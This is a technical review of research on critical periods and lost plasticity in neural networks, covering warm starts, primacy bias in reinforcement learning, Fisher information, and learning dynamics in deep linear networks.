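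The conclusion is reasonable, but the learning rate may have inflated the measured harm. With batches of 128 pictures, one pass through 1,000 pictures takes eight steps, compared with 391 for the full dataset. If Pawlak counted epochs as passes through the subset, 140 epochs took only about 1,100 steps, fewer than three ordinary epochs, but the learning rate had dropped to a seventieth of its starting value. The network would then have had to learn nearly everything at a very low learning rate. This would help explain why resetting the learning rate removed the warm-start gap but only reduced the damage from blur.

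Igl and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment that kept the learning rate and the number of updates per epoch constant, as in their wrong-label experiment. They started with a small fraction of CIFAR-10 and steadily added the rest. Test error was 23.4%, compared with 14.8% for a network trained on all the data throughout. Training error hardly differed, at 0.18% and 0.17%. Starting with too few correct examples therefore did more lasting damage than starting with a full set of examples with fixed wrong labels, which led to a test error of 19.2%.

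The pictures in a warm start are intact, but a small subset lacks much of the variation between pictures, just as blurred pictures lack fine detail. A network with 100 examples of each class can separate the classes by accidental features, such as the colour of the water behind the ships in that sample. In both cases the network can reach a low training loss with features that are inadequate for the full data, and it seems to keep relying on them afterwards. If Igl and colleagues are right, the harm should shrink again once a subset is so small that the features learned from it are nearly useless. Pawlak's results show no sign of this with 2% of the data.

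All the experiments so far put the partial data first, so they test whether the harm lasts but not whether it depends on when in training the partial data is used. A sliding-window version of the warm-start experiment, with the partial-data phase starting at different points in training, would test this.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and learns from the resulting record, so its dataset always starts small and grows. The early data is also unrepresentative. Igl and colleagues point out that early in training an agent sees only situations close to where it starts, and that the value of each situation changes as the agent improves. Many agents also learn from targets computed from their own estimates, which keep changing.

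To test whether this harms generalization, they periodically trained a fresh network to copy the agent's current behaviour, then replaced the old network with the copy. This improved average performance on unseen levels of several video games. In one game, Climber, scores rose on unseen levels but not on the training levels, as we would expect if the old network had learned features that generalized poorly.

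Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied more severe failures in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. In one experiment, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot recorded 100 steps of experience. They updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, then resumed normal training with one update per step. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

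Nobody would train an agent like that in practice, and it may have failed because its poor performance left it with no useful data to learn from. Nikishin and colleagues tested this explanation with a less extreme agent, which made nine updates per step and performed poorly. They gave its recorded experience to a new agent with random weights, which improved quickly and approached the best possible score. The data were therefore adequate, and the original agent had become unable to learn from them.

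The problem grows with the number of updates per step, because the network then trains more on each early experience before others arrive. Periodically resetting the networks, while keeping the recorded experience, more than doubled one algorithm's performance at 32 updates per step. Resetting brought no major benefit on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

It is less clear that this is the same phenomenon as the warm-start gap. A warm-started classifier fits its training data perfectly and falls short only on new pictures, whereas these agents failed in the environment where they trained. Nikishin and colleagues also describe runs in which the agent's value estimates collapsed or grew out of control, a known hazard of learning from one's own estimates that has no counterpart in image classification. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues nevertheless use "primacy bias" for all of these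 effects, including critical periods, in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025). They found that raising the learning rate relative to the size of the weights helped both warm-started classifiers and agents with many updates per step. This makes a shared cause more plausible, but larger steps could well fix several different problems.

### When a head start runs out

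Pre-training is standard practice and usually works, so warm starts can't always be harmful. Whether they help seems to depend on the amount of later data. Ash and Adams trained ResNet-18 on one image dataset and then on varying fractions of another. Pre-training often helped when the second dataset was small, but starting from random weights frequently gave better results once that dataset was large enough. When the two datasets were very different, random weights were sometimes better at every size.

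Recent work on language models finds a similar pattern of diminishing returns. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how quickly a model improves in a second stage of training. The exponent $\alpha$ that describes this improvement falls with the logarithm of $D_1$, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first stage:

$$\alpha = a - b \log D_1$$

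Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. A model with more pre-training therefore gains less from each increase in later data. This is weaker evidence of harm than a warm-start gap, since a well-trained model may gain less simply because it has less left to learn.

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses "warm start" in another sense, for building a larger model from a smaller trained one. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, but this advantage disappears after enough training tokens, or if the size increase is too great. The documented problem for these language models is therefore a temporary benefit, which is milder than the lasting loss of accuracy in image classifiers.

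## What does Fisher information show about falling plasticity?

Low test accuracy shows that a network failed to recover from an early deficit, but not what changed inside it. Training doesn't add or remove connections in an artificial network, but some come to matter far more to the output than others. Achille and colleagues used Fisher information to measure how much they matter. In a network trained without a deficit, this measure rose and then fell, peaking at about the time when blur would have done the most harm. They concluded that a network forms its important connections early and then loses the ability to rearrange them. However, the measure also falls for a more ordinary reason, and other researchers disagree about whether a high early value is good or bad for a network.

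### From a small change in the weights to a single number

Suppose we add a small change $\delta$ to the weights $w$ of a classifier. For an image $x$, the probability of each class $y$ shifts from $p_w(y|x)$ to $p_{w+\delta}(y|x)$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the size of the shift:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y p_w(y|x)\,\log\frac{p_w(y|x)}{p_{w+\delta}(y|x)}$$

It is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and positive otherwise.

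For a small $\delta$, we can expand the logarithm of the new probability to second order. Let $g_y = \nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of class $y$, and let $H_y$ be the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -\,\delta^T\,\mathbb{E}_y[g_y] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T\,\mathbb{E}_y[H_y]\,\delta$$

where $\mathbb{E}_y$ is an average over the classes, weighted by the network's own probabilities. The first term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one:

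$$\mathbb{E}_y[g_y] = \sum_y p_w\,\frac{\nabla p_w}{p_w} = \nabla \sum_y p_w = 0$$

The same fact simplifies the second term. Differentiating $g_y$ gives $H_y = \nabla^2 p_w / p_w - g_y g_y^T$, and the first part again averages to zero. Averaging over the images as well leaves

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\!\left[g_y g_y^T\right]$$

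and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Achille and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, which makes no difference to their comparisons.

The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights has a matrix with a trillion entries. Researchers usually compute only its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\!\left[\lVert g_y\rVert^2\right]$$

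Each diagonal entry measures how strongly the output responds to a change in one weight alone. If we add independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight, the expected divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$, so a high trace means that small random changes to the weights alter the output a lot. Deleting a weight with very low Fisher information hardly affects the output, so Achille and colleagues treat Fisher information as a measure of effective connectivity.

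To estimate the trace, a researcher passes a picture through the network and draws a class at random from the network's predicted probabilities. The researcher then computes the gradient of that class's log-probability, sums the squares of its entries, and averages this sum over many pictures. The class has to come from the network's predictions because the derivation averages over them. The true label isn't used, since Fisher information describes how the output would change.

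Many researchers use the true label anyway, which gives the "empirical" Fisher information. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared several ways of computing Fisher information within a method that protects old skills during new training. On a sequence of CIFAR-10 tasks, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation and 83.3% with the empirical one. On handwritten digits, the best accuracies were almost equal, but a common shortcut, averaging a batch's gradients before squaring them, needed a protection strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. We therefore can't compare the size of the trace across papers that compute it differently. The choice also affects the trend. When Achille and colleagues tracked ordinary training gradients, which use the true labels, they found no clear pattern and no relation to critical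 periods.

### The trace rises and then falls

In a ResNet trained on sharp pictures, the trace rose steeply at first, then fell once test accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy kept improving slightly. An approximation that also included the off-diagonal entries showed the same trend. The fall was unexpected because Fisher information can also measure how much a network's weights store about its training data, and one would expect that amount to grow as long as the network learns. Achille and colleagues call the rise a memorization phase and the fall a reorganization or forgetting phase, in which the network discards redundant connections and irrelevant detail.

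They then compared the trace with $S_k(t)$, the sensitivity to blur in their sliding-window experiments. For windows of 40 and 60 epochs, they fitted the formula

$$F(t) = a\,e^{c\,S_k(t)} + b$$

where $F(t)$ is the trace at epoch $t$ and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are free constants. The two curves matched closely. This is a notable result because the measurements have little in common. The trace describes an undamaged network at one moment in its training, while each point on the sensitivity curve is the final test error of a different network that trained through a period of blur.

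But three free constants can adjust the offset, height and shape of a hump, so most of the evidence comes from the timing of the two peaks. Any other quantity that is highest while a network is learning quickly would peak at about the same time. So the match doesn't show that a change in Fisher information opens or closes the critical period.

Blur also raised the trace, which stayed well above normal after the images became sharp. Achille and colleagues suggest that the images were too corrupted to classify, so the network had to memorize each one's label. This explanation fits noise better than blur, which leaves the classes partly recognizable. The result also makes the trace a poor measure of plasticity. If a low trace meant low plasticity, the network first trained on blurred images should have adapted better than the normal one, because its trace was higher.

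Later papers interpret the Fisher information trace in opposite ways. *Intrinsic preservation of plasticity in continual quantum learning* (2025) treats a decline in the trace over 3,000 successive tasks as a sign of lost plasticity. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that a low, stable trace can indicate that a network is more capable of further learning.

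### Middle layers and top layers

Achille and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements are more direct evidence about plasticity, because they follow what happens in a network after its blur ends. For these they used their original convolutional network, in which the layers have more distinct roles than in a ResNet. The loss of this network is more irregular, which makes the ordinary estimate noisy, so they measured how much random noise each weight could tolerate. They looked for the noise variances $\Sigma_{ii}$ that minimize

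$$\mathbb{E}_{w'\sim N(w,\Sigma)}[L(w')] - \beta \log|\Sigma|$$

The first term penalizes noise that raises the loss, and the second rewards noise in general. The best variance for a weight is $\beta$ divided by the curvature of the loss along that weight, so a weight that tolerates little noise has high curvature and, approximately, high Fisher information.

Without a deficit, layers three, four and five had the largest shares of the total Fisher information. These layers process features of intermediate size, which are the most informative in CIFAR-10 pictures. With blur, the top layers, especially layer six, had the largest share. When the blur ended early, layer six quickly lost information and the middle layers gained it. When the blur lasted until epoch 100, the shares hardly changed afterwards and the middle layers remained underdeveloped. Turning the pictures upside down, which does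 no lasting harm, did not alter the distribution.

Achille and colleagues use the term "information plasticity" for a network's ability to redistribute information among its layers. On their account, the critical period ends when the network loses this ability. A network switched to sharp pictures late in training can still change its weights, but it continues to depend on the wrong layers.

The shares may instead have stayed fixed because the decayed learning rate was making every layer change slowly by epoch 100. Repeating the measurement after a learning-rate reset like Pawlak's would help distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy recovered and the middle layers regained their share, that would support the idea that the balance between layers matters, but it would also show that the network had not permanently lost the ability to change that balance.

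The trace also depends on the scale of the weights. The network used batch normalization, which standardizes the values inside each layer across a batch of pictures, so multiplying all of a layer's weights by a constant $c$ leaves the output unchanged. A change to any weight must then be $c$ times as large to have the same effect, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of $c$ and the layer's trace by a factor of $c^2$. For example, halving the weights quadruples the layer's trace without changing the network's output. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) lists invariance to such rewriting of the weights as a powerful property of the Fisher norm, $\delta^T F \delta$, but the trace does not have this property. Part of the difference in trace between layers could therefore come from the size of their weights, not from how much the network depends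 on them.

### Narrow passes and wide valleys

Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss, so we can picture training as movement across a landscape whose height is the loss. Achille and colleagues suggest that a rising trace means the network is entering a narrow, steep-sided pass, and a falling trace means it has come out into a wide valley. Early training data help determine which valley the network enters. If the data change after that, the network is trapped in a valley suited to the old data.

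They prefer this picture to the simpler idea that blur draws the network towards a single bad solution. If that were true, a network would either reach that solution or escape from it, but final accuracy falls gradually as the blur lasts longer. A series of passes could produce a gradual decline, because longer blur would take the network through more of them.

The idea that ridges of high loss trap the network remains a hypothesis, because the trace measures curvature only at the network's current weights, not the height of the surrounding ridges. A more direct test would measure the loss along paths between the weights of a damaged network and those of a healthy one. If even the lowest-loss path researchers could find crossed a ridge, that would be evidence for a trap.

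When Golatkar and colleagues switched regularization on or off late in training, the weights kept moving but test accuracy hardly changed. So the networks were not stuck at one point, though they may have been confined to a region of similar solutions. That would fit the valley picture, but the movement alone doesn't show that a barrier surrounded the region.

### Confidence also lowers the trace

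A model with a single weight shows why a falling trace need not mean that connections have become fixed. Let the model choose between two classes and give the first a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}$$

The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $w$ is $(1-p)x$ for the first class and $-px$ for the second. Squaring these and averaging them with the model's own probabilities gives

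$$F = p(1-p)^2x^2 + (1-p)p^2x^2 = p(1-p)x^2$$

In the table, $x=1$ and the first class is correct. The table also shows the empirical Fisher information, $(1-p)^2$, and the size of the gradient, $p$, if the label switched to the other class.

| Probability of the correct class | Fisher information | Empirical version | Gradient after the label switches |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
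| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

As the model becomes confident, Fisher information falls to 4% of its starting value, but the weight is no harder to move. If the label switches, the first training step is almost twice as large as it would have been at the start. The weight does have further to travel, since $w$ is about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99 and must fall below zero before the model prefers the other class. The extra distance could slow relearning, but Fisher information doesn't measure it.

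The same factor appears in a full classifier. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the weights, and $p$ is now the list of class probabilities, then

$$F = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J^T\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^T\right)J\right]$$

The middle factor approaches zero as the network becomes certain of one class, so the trace can fall even if the scores depend on the weights just as strongly as before.

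Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found evidence that this happens in real networks in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They tracked the largest curvature of the loss in any direction while training on CIFAR-10 images. With cross-entropy loss, this curvature fell near the end of training. With squared error, which has no confidence factor, it rose almost throughout. They also measured the largest eigenvalue of the average of $J^TJ$, which leaves out the confidence factor. This eigenvalue kept rising while the cross-entropy curvature fell, so the class scores were becoming more sensitive to the weights. Their networks and training method differed from those in the blur experiments, and they measured curvature in one direction instead of the trace.

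Golatkar and colleagues report that, in networks much like those in the blur experiments, the size of $J^TJ$ remained roughly constant during training while Fisher information changed markedly. This suggests that growing confidence accounts for much of the fall in Fisher information. It can't account for the rise, because the confidence factor is already close to its maximum in an untrained network, which spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes.

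The fall in the trace is therefore weak evidence for a loss of plasticity. A network trained on upside-down pictures also becomes confident, yet it adapts quickly when the pictures are turned upright. The fixed balance between layers is better evidence, because a drop in confidence-weighted sensitivity that affected every layer equally would leave each layer's share unchanged.

### Does a high early peak help or harm?

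Golatkar and colleagues found that networks with a higher trace early in training generalized better. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, switching weight decay on or off at various times. Weight decay raised the peak of the trace but had a negligible effect on its final value. Across these networks, peak trace had a correlation of 0.92 with test accuracy, while final trace had a correlation of 0.29 that was not statistically significant.

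This counts against a popular explanation of generalization, in which networks generalize because training ends in a flat part of the loss landscape. Golatkar and colleagues also describe the early increase in Fisher information as responsible for generalization, but their experiment doesn't establish that. They varied the timing of weight decay, which could have raised both the trace of the Fisher information and the accuracy without one causing the other.

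Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020). They trained image classifiers at different learning rates and measured the trace of the Fisher information matrix within the first two to seven epochs. Low learning rates led to a high early trace and poor test accuracy, even though nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. The pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

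A low learning rate could also cause both effects independently, so they intervened on the trace. They added a penalty to the loss:

$$L(w) + \alpha\left\lVert \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_w \ell(x_i,\hat{y}_i)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $\ell$ is the loss on one picture, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and each label $\hat{y}_i$ comes from the network's own predictions. The penalty is an inexpensive stand-in for the trace, and the two correlated strongly during most of training. These are the results for two networks without data augmentation:

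| Network and data | Training | Peak trace | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | Best learning rate | 50.9 | 45.9% |
| | Low learning rate | 148.2 | 36.9% |
| | Low learning rate with penalty | 64.9 | 49.9% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Best learning rate | 24.2 | 76.9% |
| | Low learning rate | 52.1 | 71.3% |
| | Low learning rate with penalty | 19.6 | 79.7% |

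The penalty more than made up for the low learning rate. Even with the best learning rate and ordinary data augmentation, it improved accuracy in four of five cases, by over five points in two of them. When Jastrzębski and colleagues introduced it later in training, it helped much less and no longer made up for the low learning rate, although a short delay at the start seemed to help slightly.

The effects of the early phase also lasted. The researchers trained two ResNets for 20 epochs, one with a low Fisher information trace and one with a high trace, then continued training eight copies of each under identical settings. The copies that began with a high trace always ended in sharper parts of the loss landscape.

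These experiments give stronger evidence than Golatkar and colleagues' that the trace plays a causal role, but the penalty changes more than the trace. It also slows learning on wrongly labelled pictures more than on correctly labelled ones. When a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels were random, the penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%. Less memorization could explain the benefit, and the lower trace could be a by-product. The peak trace also doesn't predict accuracy exactly. When the gradient with respect to the input pixels was penalized, VGG-11's peak trace was 103, twice the peak with the best learning rate, but its accuracy was only 0.6 points lower. These networks saw the same kind of data throughout training, so the experiments concern generalization, not the ability to adapt when the data change.

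Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, studied agents that control simulated robots and whose data do change. They saw the trace rise and fall in the same way, and interpreted this as the mark of primacy bias. Their remedy regularly adds noise to the weights, with more noise where Fisher information is low. On a humanoid robot that is difficult to control, it cut the peak trace from 2 million to under 500,000 in the network that estimates future rewards, and raised the average score from 95 to 150. It did not improve final scores on the cheetah robot. A lower trace again went with better performance, but the noise could have helped for reasons other than lowering the trace. The argument is also somewhat circular, because they define primacy bias by the shape of the trace and then cite a changed trace as evidence that the bias has shrunk.

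### Reconciling the two results

Golatkar and colleagues noticed that their result was also the opposite of that in the blur experiments, where damaged networks had the higher trace. They suggested that both too little and too much curvature might be harmful. That is possible, but Jastrzębski and colleagues' results show no sign of harm from low curvature. In their small convolutional network, the penalty lowered the peak trace below its value at the best learning rate, and accuracy still rose.

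The scale of the weights is a simpler explanation. Weight decay makes the weights smaller, and in a network with batch normalization, such as Golatkar and colleagues' ResNet-18, smaller weights raise the trace without changing the output. Smaller weights also make each training step larger relative to the weights. Golatkar and colleagues found that this relative step size, measured over the first 100 epochs, had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, slightly higher than that of the peak trace. In most of Jastrzębski and colleagues' networks, which had no batch normalization, larger steps came from a higher learning rate, which lowered the trace.

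Both groups may therefore have found that large early steps improve generalization, and the trace may have moved in opposite directions because they enlarged the steps in different ways. A first test would be to multiply each layer's trace by the squared norm of its weights, which removes the effect of scale in layers with batch normalization. If this correction eliminated Golatkar and colleagues' correlation, it would also resolve most of the conflict.

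## Why do critical periods appear even in linear networks?

Kleinman and colleagues found that early deficits have lasting effects even in deep linear networks. These networks have several layers of weights, but they are simple enough to solve mathematically because each unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged. Image classifiers are too complicated to solve, which is partly why it is so hard to separate a loss of plasticity in them from small steps, growing confidence or the scale of the weights. The study examined one linear network in which two pathways produce a shared output and another that fills in the missing entries of a matrix. Only the matrix-filling network shows a loss of performance.

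### How a linear network learns

A linear network with $D$ layers multiplies its input by $D$ matrices in turn:

$$y = W_D \cdots W_2 W_1 x = Wx$$

The product of the layers' weight matrices is a single matrix, so a deep linear network can't represent anything that a single layer can't. But it learns differently, because each layer's gradient depends on the weights in all the others. *Make Haste Slowly*, a 2025 theory paper on nonlinear networks, therefore describes deep linear networks as a tractable model of how depth by itself affects learning.

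Any matrix is a sum of independent components, called singular modes:

$$W = \sum_r s_r\, u_r v_r^T$$

Mode $r$ maps the input pattern $v_r$ to the output pattern $u_r$, and its singular value $s_r$ is the strength of this mapping. The rank of the matrix is the number of modes with a singular value above zero.

One task in this literature has eight items and 15 properties arranged as a family tree. All eight items share one property, each half shares another, each pair shares a third, and each item has one property of its own. The strongest mode, with a singular value of about 3.9, represents what all eight items share. The next (2.6) separates the two halves, and two more (1.7 each) separate the pairs within each half. The four weakest (1 each) separate the two items in each pair.

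Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how fast a network learns each mode. They assumed uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the modes from mixing. In the simplest case, each layer contributes the same factor $a$ to a mode, so the mode's current strength is $k = a^D$. If the target strength is $s$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-k)^2$, gradient descent changes each factor at a rate proportional to $a^{D-1}(s-k)$. By the chain rule, the strength then changes at the rate

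$$\tau\frac{dk}{dt} = D\,k^{2-2/D}\,(s-k)$$

where $\tau$ is a time scale that shrinks as the learning rate rises. The last factor is the remaining error. The factor $k^{2-2/D}$ comes from depth. It equals one in a single layer, but in a deeper network it is tiny while the mode is weak, so weak modes grow slowly even when the error is large.

At depth two, the solution for a starting strength $k_0$ is

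$$k(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/k_0}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. The mode barely grows at first, then rises quickly, then levels off as the error approaches zero. It reaches half its target after $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/k_0 - 1)$. For a mode that starts at 0.01, this time is $0.35\tau$ if the target is 10 and $2.3\tau$ if the target is 1, so the network learns strong modes first.

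Saxe and colleagues found that these curves closely matched linear networks with small random weights. The curves also matched a nonlinear network on one task, though the researchers warn that this second match probably depends on the problem.

### Two pathways with one output

To study what happens when one source of information is temporarily blocked, Kleinman and colleagues used a model that Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, had introduced. Two pathways, A and B, receive the same input, and the network adds their outputs:

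$$y = \left(W_A^D \cdots W_A^1 + W_B^D \cdots W_B^1\right)x$$

Let $k_A$ and $k_B$ be the strengths of one mode in the two pathways. Training ends when $k_A + k_B = s$, and every split that adds up to $s$ gives the same output.

Kleinman and colleagues allowed the last layer of a pathway to differ from the others. If $p_A$ is the last layer's contribution to the mode and $q_A$ is that of each earlier layer, then $k_A = p_A\,q_A^{D-1}$ and

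$$\tau\frac{dq_A}{dt} = q_A^{D-2}\,p_A\,(s-k_A-k_B), \qquad \tau\frac{dp_A}{dt} = q_A^{D-1}\,(s-k_A-k_B)$$

The equations for B have the same form. The pathways affect each other only through the shared error $s-k_A-k_B$. As A learns the mode, the error shrinks, which leaves less for B to learn. The researchers call this competition. When all the layers in a pathway contribute equally, the equations reduce to

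$$\tau\frac{dk_A}{dt} = D\,k_A^{2-2/D}\,(s-k_A-k_B)$$

Suppose that the target is 10, that both pathways start at 0.01, and that we freeze B's weights until A reaches 1. (This example is our own calculation from the equations, not one of Kleinman and colleagues' results.) Once B can learn again, we can divide one pathway's equation by the other's, which cancels the shared error:

$$\frac{dk_A}{dk_B} = \left(\frac{k_A}{k_B}\right)^{2-2/D}$$

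At depth one, the right-hand side is 1, so both pathways gain the same amount and A keeps its lead of 0.99. At depth two, both grow by the same percentage, so A remains 100 times as strong as the other. At depth three, A grows by a larger percentage, so it becomes more than 100 times as strong.

The middle column of the table gives the final strengths. The last column repeats the calculation with $q^2-p^2=1$, as in Kleinman and colleagues' first simulations, so that the earlier layers start near 1 instead of near zero.

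| Depth of each pathway | A and B, all layers equally small | A and B, earlier layers near 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5.5 and 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.90 and 0.10 | 8.1 and 1.9 |
| 3 | 9.99 and 0.01 | 9.3 and 0.7 |

Depth increases the effect of the deficit in both columns, but the starting weights also matter a lot. When the weights in the earlier layers start near 1, even a pathway with almost no output can learn quickly after the deficit ends.

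In the same equations, freezing B has less effect the later it starts. At depth two with small weights, A takes about $0.24\tau$ to grow from 0.01 to 1. If we freeze B for that long, starting when both pathways have reached 1, the final strengths of A and B are 8.9 and 1.1. If we start when both have reached 4, they are 5.9 and 4.1. Once both have reached 5, the error is zero and freezing B changes nothing. The network becomes less sensitive only because less of the mode remains to be learned. The learning rate and the number of adjustable weights stay the same.

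### Early, middle and late deficits

Kleinman and colleagues first solved the equations for a single mode with a target of 10, using 100 random starts and depths from 2 to 13. Freezing B for the first 15 epochs shifted the mode towards A, and the shift grew with depth. Freezing B from epoch 100 to 115 made almost no difference.

The 150-epoch deficits mentioned earlier came from a complete network that they trained on the family-tree task, with four layers of 100 units in each pathway. B still produced its output while its weights were frozen, so A had to learn only what that output left unexplained. The result depended on when the deficit began:

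- **Epoch 0:** A learned all eight modes.
- **Epoch 400:** The pathways had already learned the four strongest modes and continued to share them equally. A learned most or all of the four weakest.
- **Epoch 750:** The pathways had learned all eight modes and continued to share them equally.

Each mode therefore has its own sensitive period, which lasts until the network has learned that mode. A deficit in the middle of training can change how the network represents fine distinctions between items without affecting the broad ones. The researchers saw much the same pattern in three-layer pathways with two common kinds of nonlinear unit. With one kind, the mid-training deficit also slightly disturbed modes that the network had partly learned.

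The equal sharing after a late deficit depends on the two pathways having started with weights of the same size. Shi and colleagues instead started theirs from independent random weights and applied no deficit. At depth two, the pathways divided the modes fairly evenly, but by depth seven the strongest modes were mostly in one pathway or the other. Which pathway learned a given mode varied with the random start. In deep pathways, an early deficit therefore determines which pathway dominates a split that might have become uneven anyway.

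More importantly, the deficit does not make this network less accurate. Kleinman and colleagues note that it learned the same overall mapping in every case. Pathway B learns little after an early deficit because pathway A has left it almost nothing to learn. The experiment is therefore good evidence that early conditions can permanently affect a network's internal organization, but it doesn't show the lasting harm seen in the blur experiments. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, a 2024 paper on networks that stop being trainable, draws a similar distinction, attributing Kleinman and colleagues' effect to "manufactured defects" in one half of the network, for which the other half compensates. An unequal split could still become harmful if the two pathways later received different information, as they do in experiments on networks with two inputs.

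### Larger steps can restore the balance

Even the unequal split may not be permanent. The equations above treat training as continuous, which is a good approximation only when the learning rate is small. Kim and Lee (2026) studied larger steps in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*.

Their argument depends on the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies a small error by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta$ is greater than $2/\lambda$, each step overshoots by more than the last and the network can't settle there. For pathways whose layers contribute equally, the curvature associated with one mode is

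$$\lambda = D\left(k_A^{2-2/D} + k_B^{2-2/D}\right)$$

At depth two, the curvature of the loss is the same however the pathways divide the mode. At greater depths, it is highest when one pathway carries the whole mode and lowest when the pathways share it equally. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, with a depth of 20 and a target strength of 1, the formula gives a curvature of 20 for the single-pathway solution and about 10.7 for an equal split. Gradient descent with a step size between roughly 0.10 and 0.19 is therefore unstable at the single-pathway solution but stable at the equal split.

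With such steps, training has two stages. First, one pathway becomes stronger than the other, as before, because the curvature is low while the mode is weak. Then, as the leading pathway nears the target, the curvature rises and the output starts to swing above and below the correct value. These oscillations gradually transfer strength to the weaker pathway until the solution is flat enough to be stable. A nonlinear network with two three-layer pathways behaved the same way. If the step is too large, the leading pathway overshoots so far that its strength changes sign and the rebalancing fails.

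Kim and Lee's pathways became unequal because they started with slightly different weights, not because of a deficit. However, a network just after a deficit also has one strong pathway and one weak one, so the same mathematics should apply. The uneven split between pathways doesn't require a falling learning rate, but the size of the rate still matters, because a large enough constant rate could probably undo the split at depth three or more.

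### Filling in a matrix

Kleinman and colleagues' second model, matrix completion, has a real measure of performance on unseen data. The network sees some of the entries in a table and must predict the rest. A standard example is a table of film ratings in which each viewer has rated only a few films. This is possible when the table has low rank, because a small number of patterns, such as a taste for comedies, explain most of the entries.

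If $M$ is the true matrix and $\Omega$ is the set of visible entries, the loss is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}(M_{ij}-W_{ij})^2, \qquad W = W_D\cdots W_1$$

Kleinman and colleagues used 100 × 100 matrices. They trained a network on one task for varying lengths of time, then on a final matrix of rank 5 for another 30,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. In one experiment, the network trained first on a different matrix of rank 10, with 2,000 of the 10,000 entries visible in both phases. In a second experiment, a small version of the warm-start experiments with image classifiers, it trained first on 1,000 entries of the final matrix and then on 1,500.

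In both experiments, a long enough first phase raised the final error at depths two and three but not at depth one. These are the average squared errors per entry without any pre-training:

| Depth | 2,000 visible entries | 1,500 visible entries |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.118 |

Pre-training did not harm the depth-one network because that network never learns to predict the hidden entries. Each of its weights is a single entry of the matrix, and a hidden entry has no effect on the loss, so its weight never changes. Its predictions for the hidden entries are equally poor with or without pre-training, which makes it a weak control. Comparing depths two and three is more informative. Pre-training had the larger effect at depth three, but the deeper network also predicted the hidden entries far better without pre-training, so part of its greater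 sensitivity may come from having more accuracy to lose.

### Why surplus modes survive

Deep networks do well at matrix completion because they tend to find low-rank solutions without any instruction to do so. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, traced this to the way that singular modes grow. They proved that mode $r$ of the product matrix, with strength $k_r$, changes at the rate

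$$\tau\frac{dk_r}{dt} = -D\,k_r^{2-2/D}\;u_r^T\,\nabla L(W)\,v_r$$

This is a general version of the earlier equation, and the last part measures how much the loss would change if the mode grew. When the weights start small, the few modes that explain the most data grow first. They soon remove most of the error, while the other modes are still so weak that they hardly grow. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, networks of depth three and four recovered low-rank matrices much better than a network of depth two when few entries were visible. With more visible entries, all three depths did well.

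*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) argues that this tendency is better described as reducing a matrix's rank than as reducing any of the usual measures of its size. In some problems, all of those measures grow without limit while the rank falls towards its minimum.

Pre-training on a rank-10 matrix removes the small starting weights on which this tendency depends. The network begins the new task with up to ten strong modes, which can all change quickly. It can use all ten to fit the visible entries, even though five would be enough. Once those entries match, the loss and its gradient are zero, so the surplus modes stay in the network and distort its predictions for the hidden entries.

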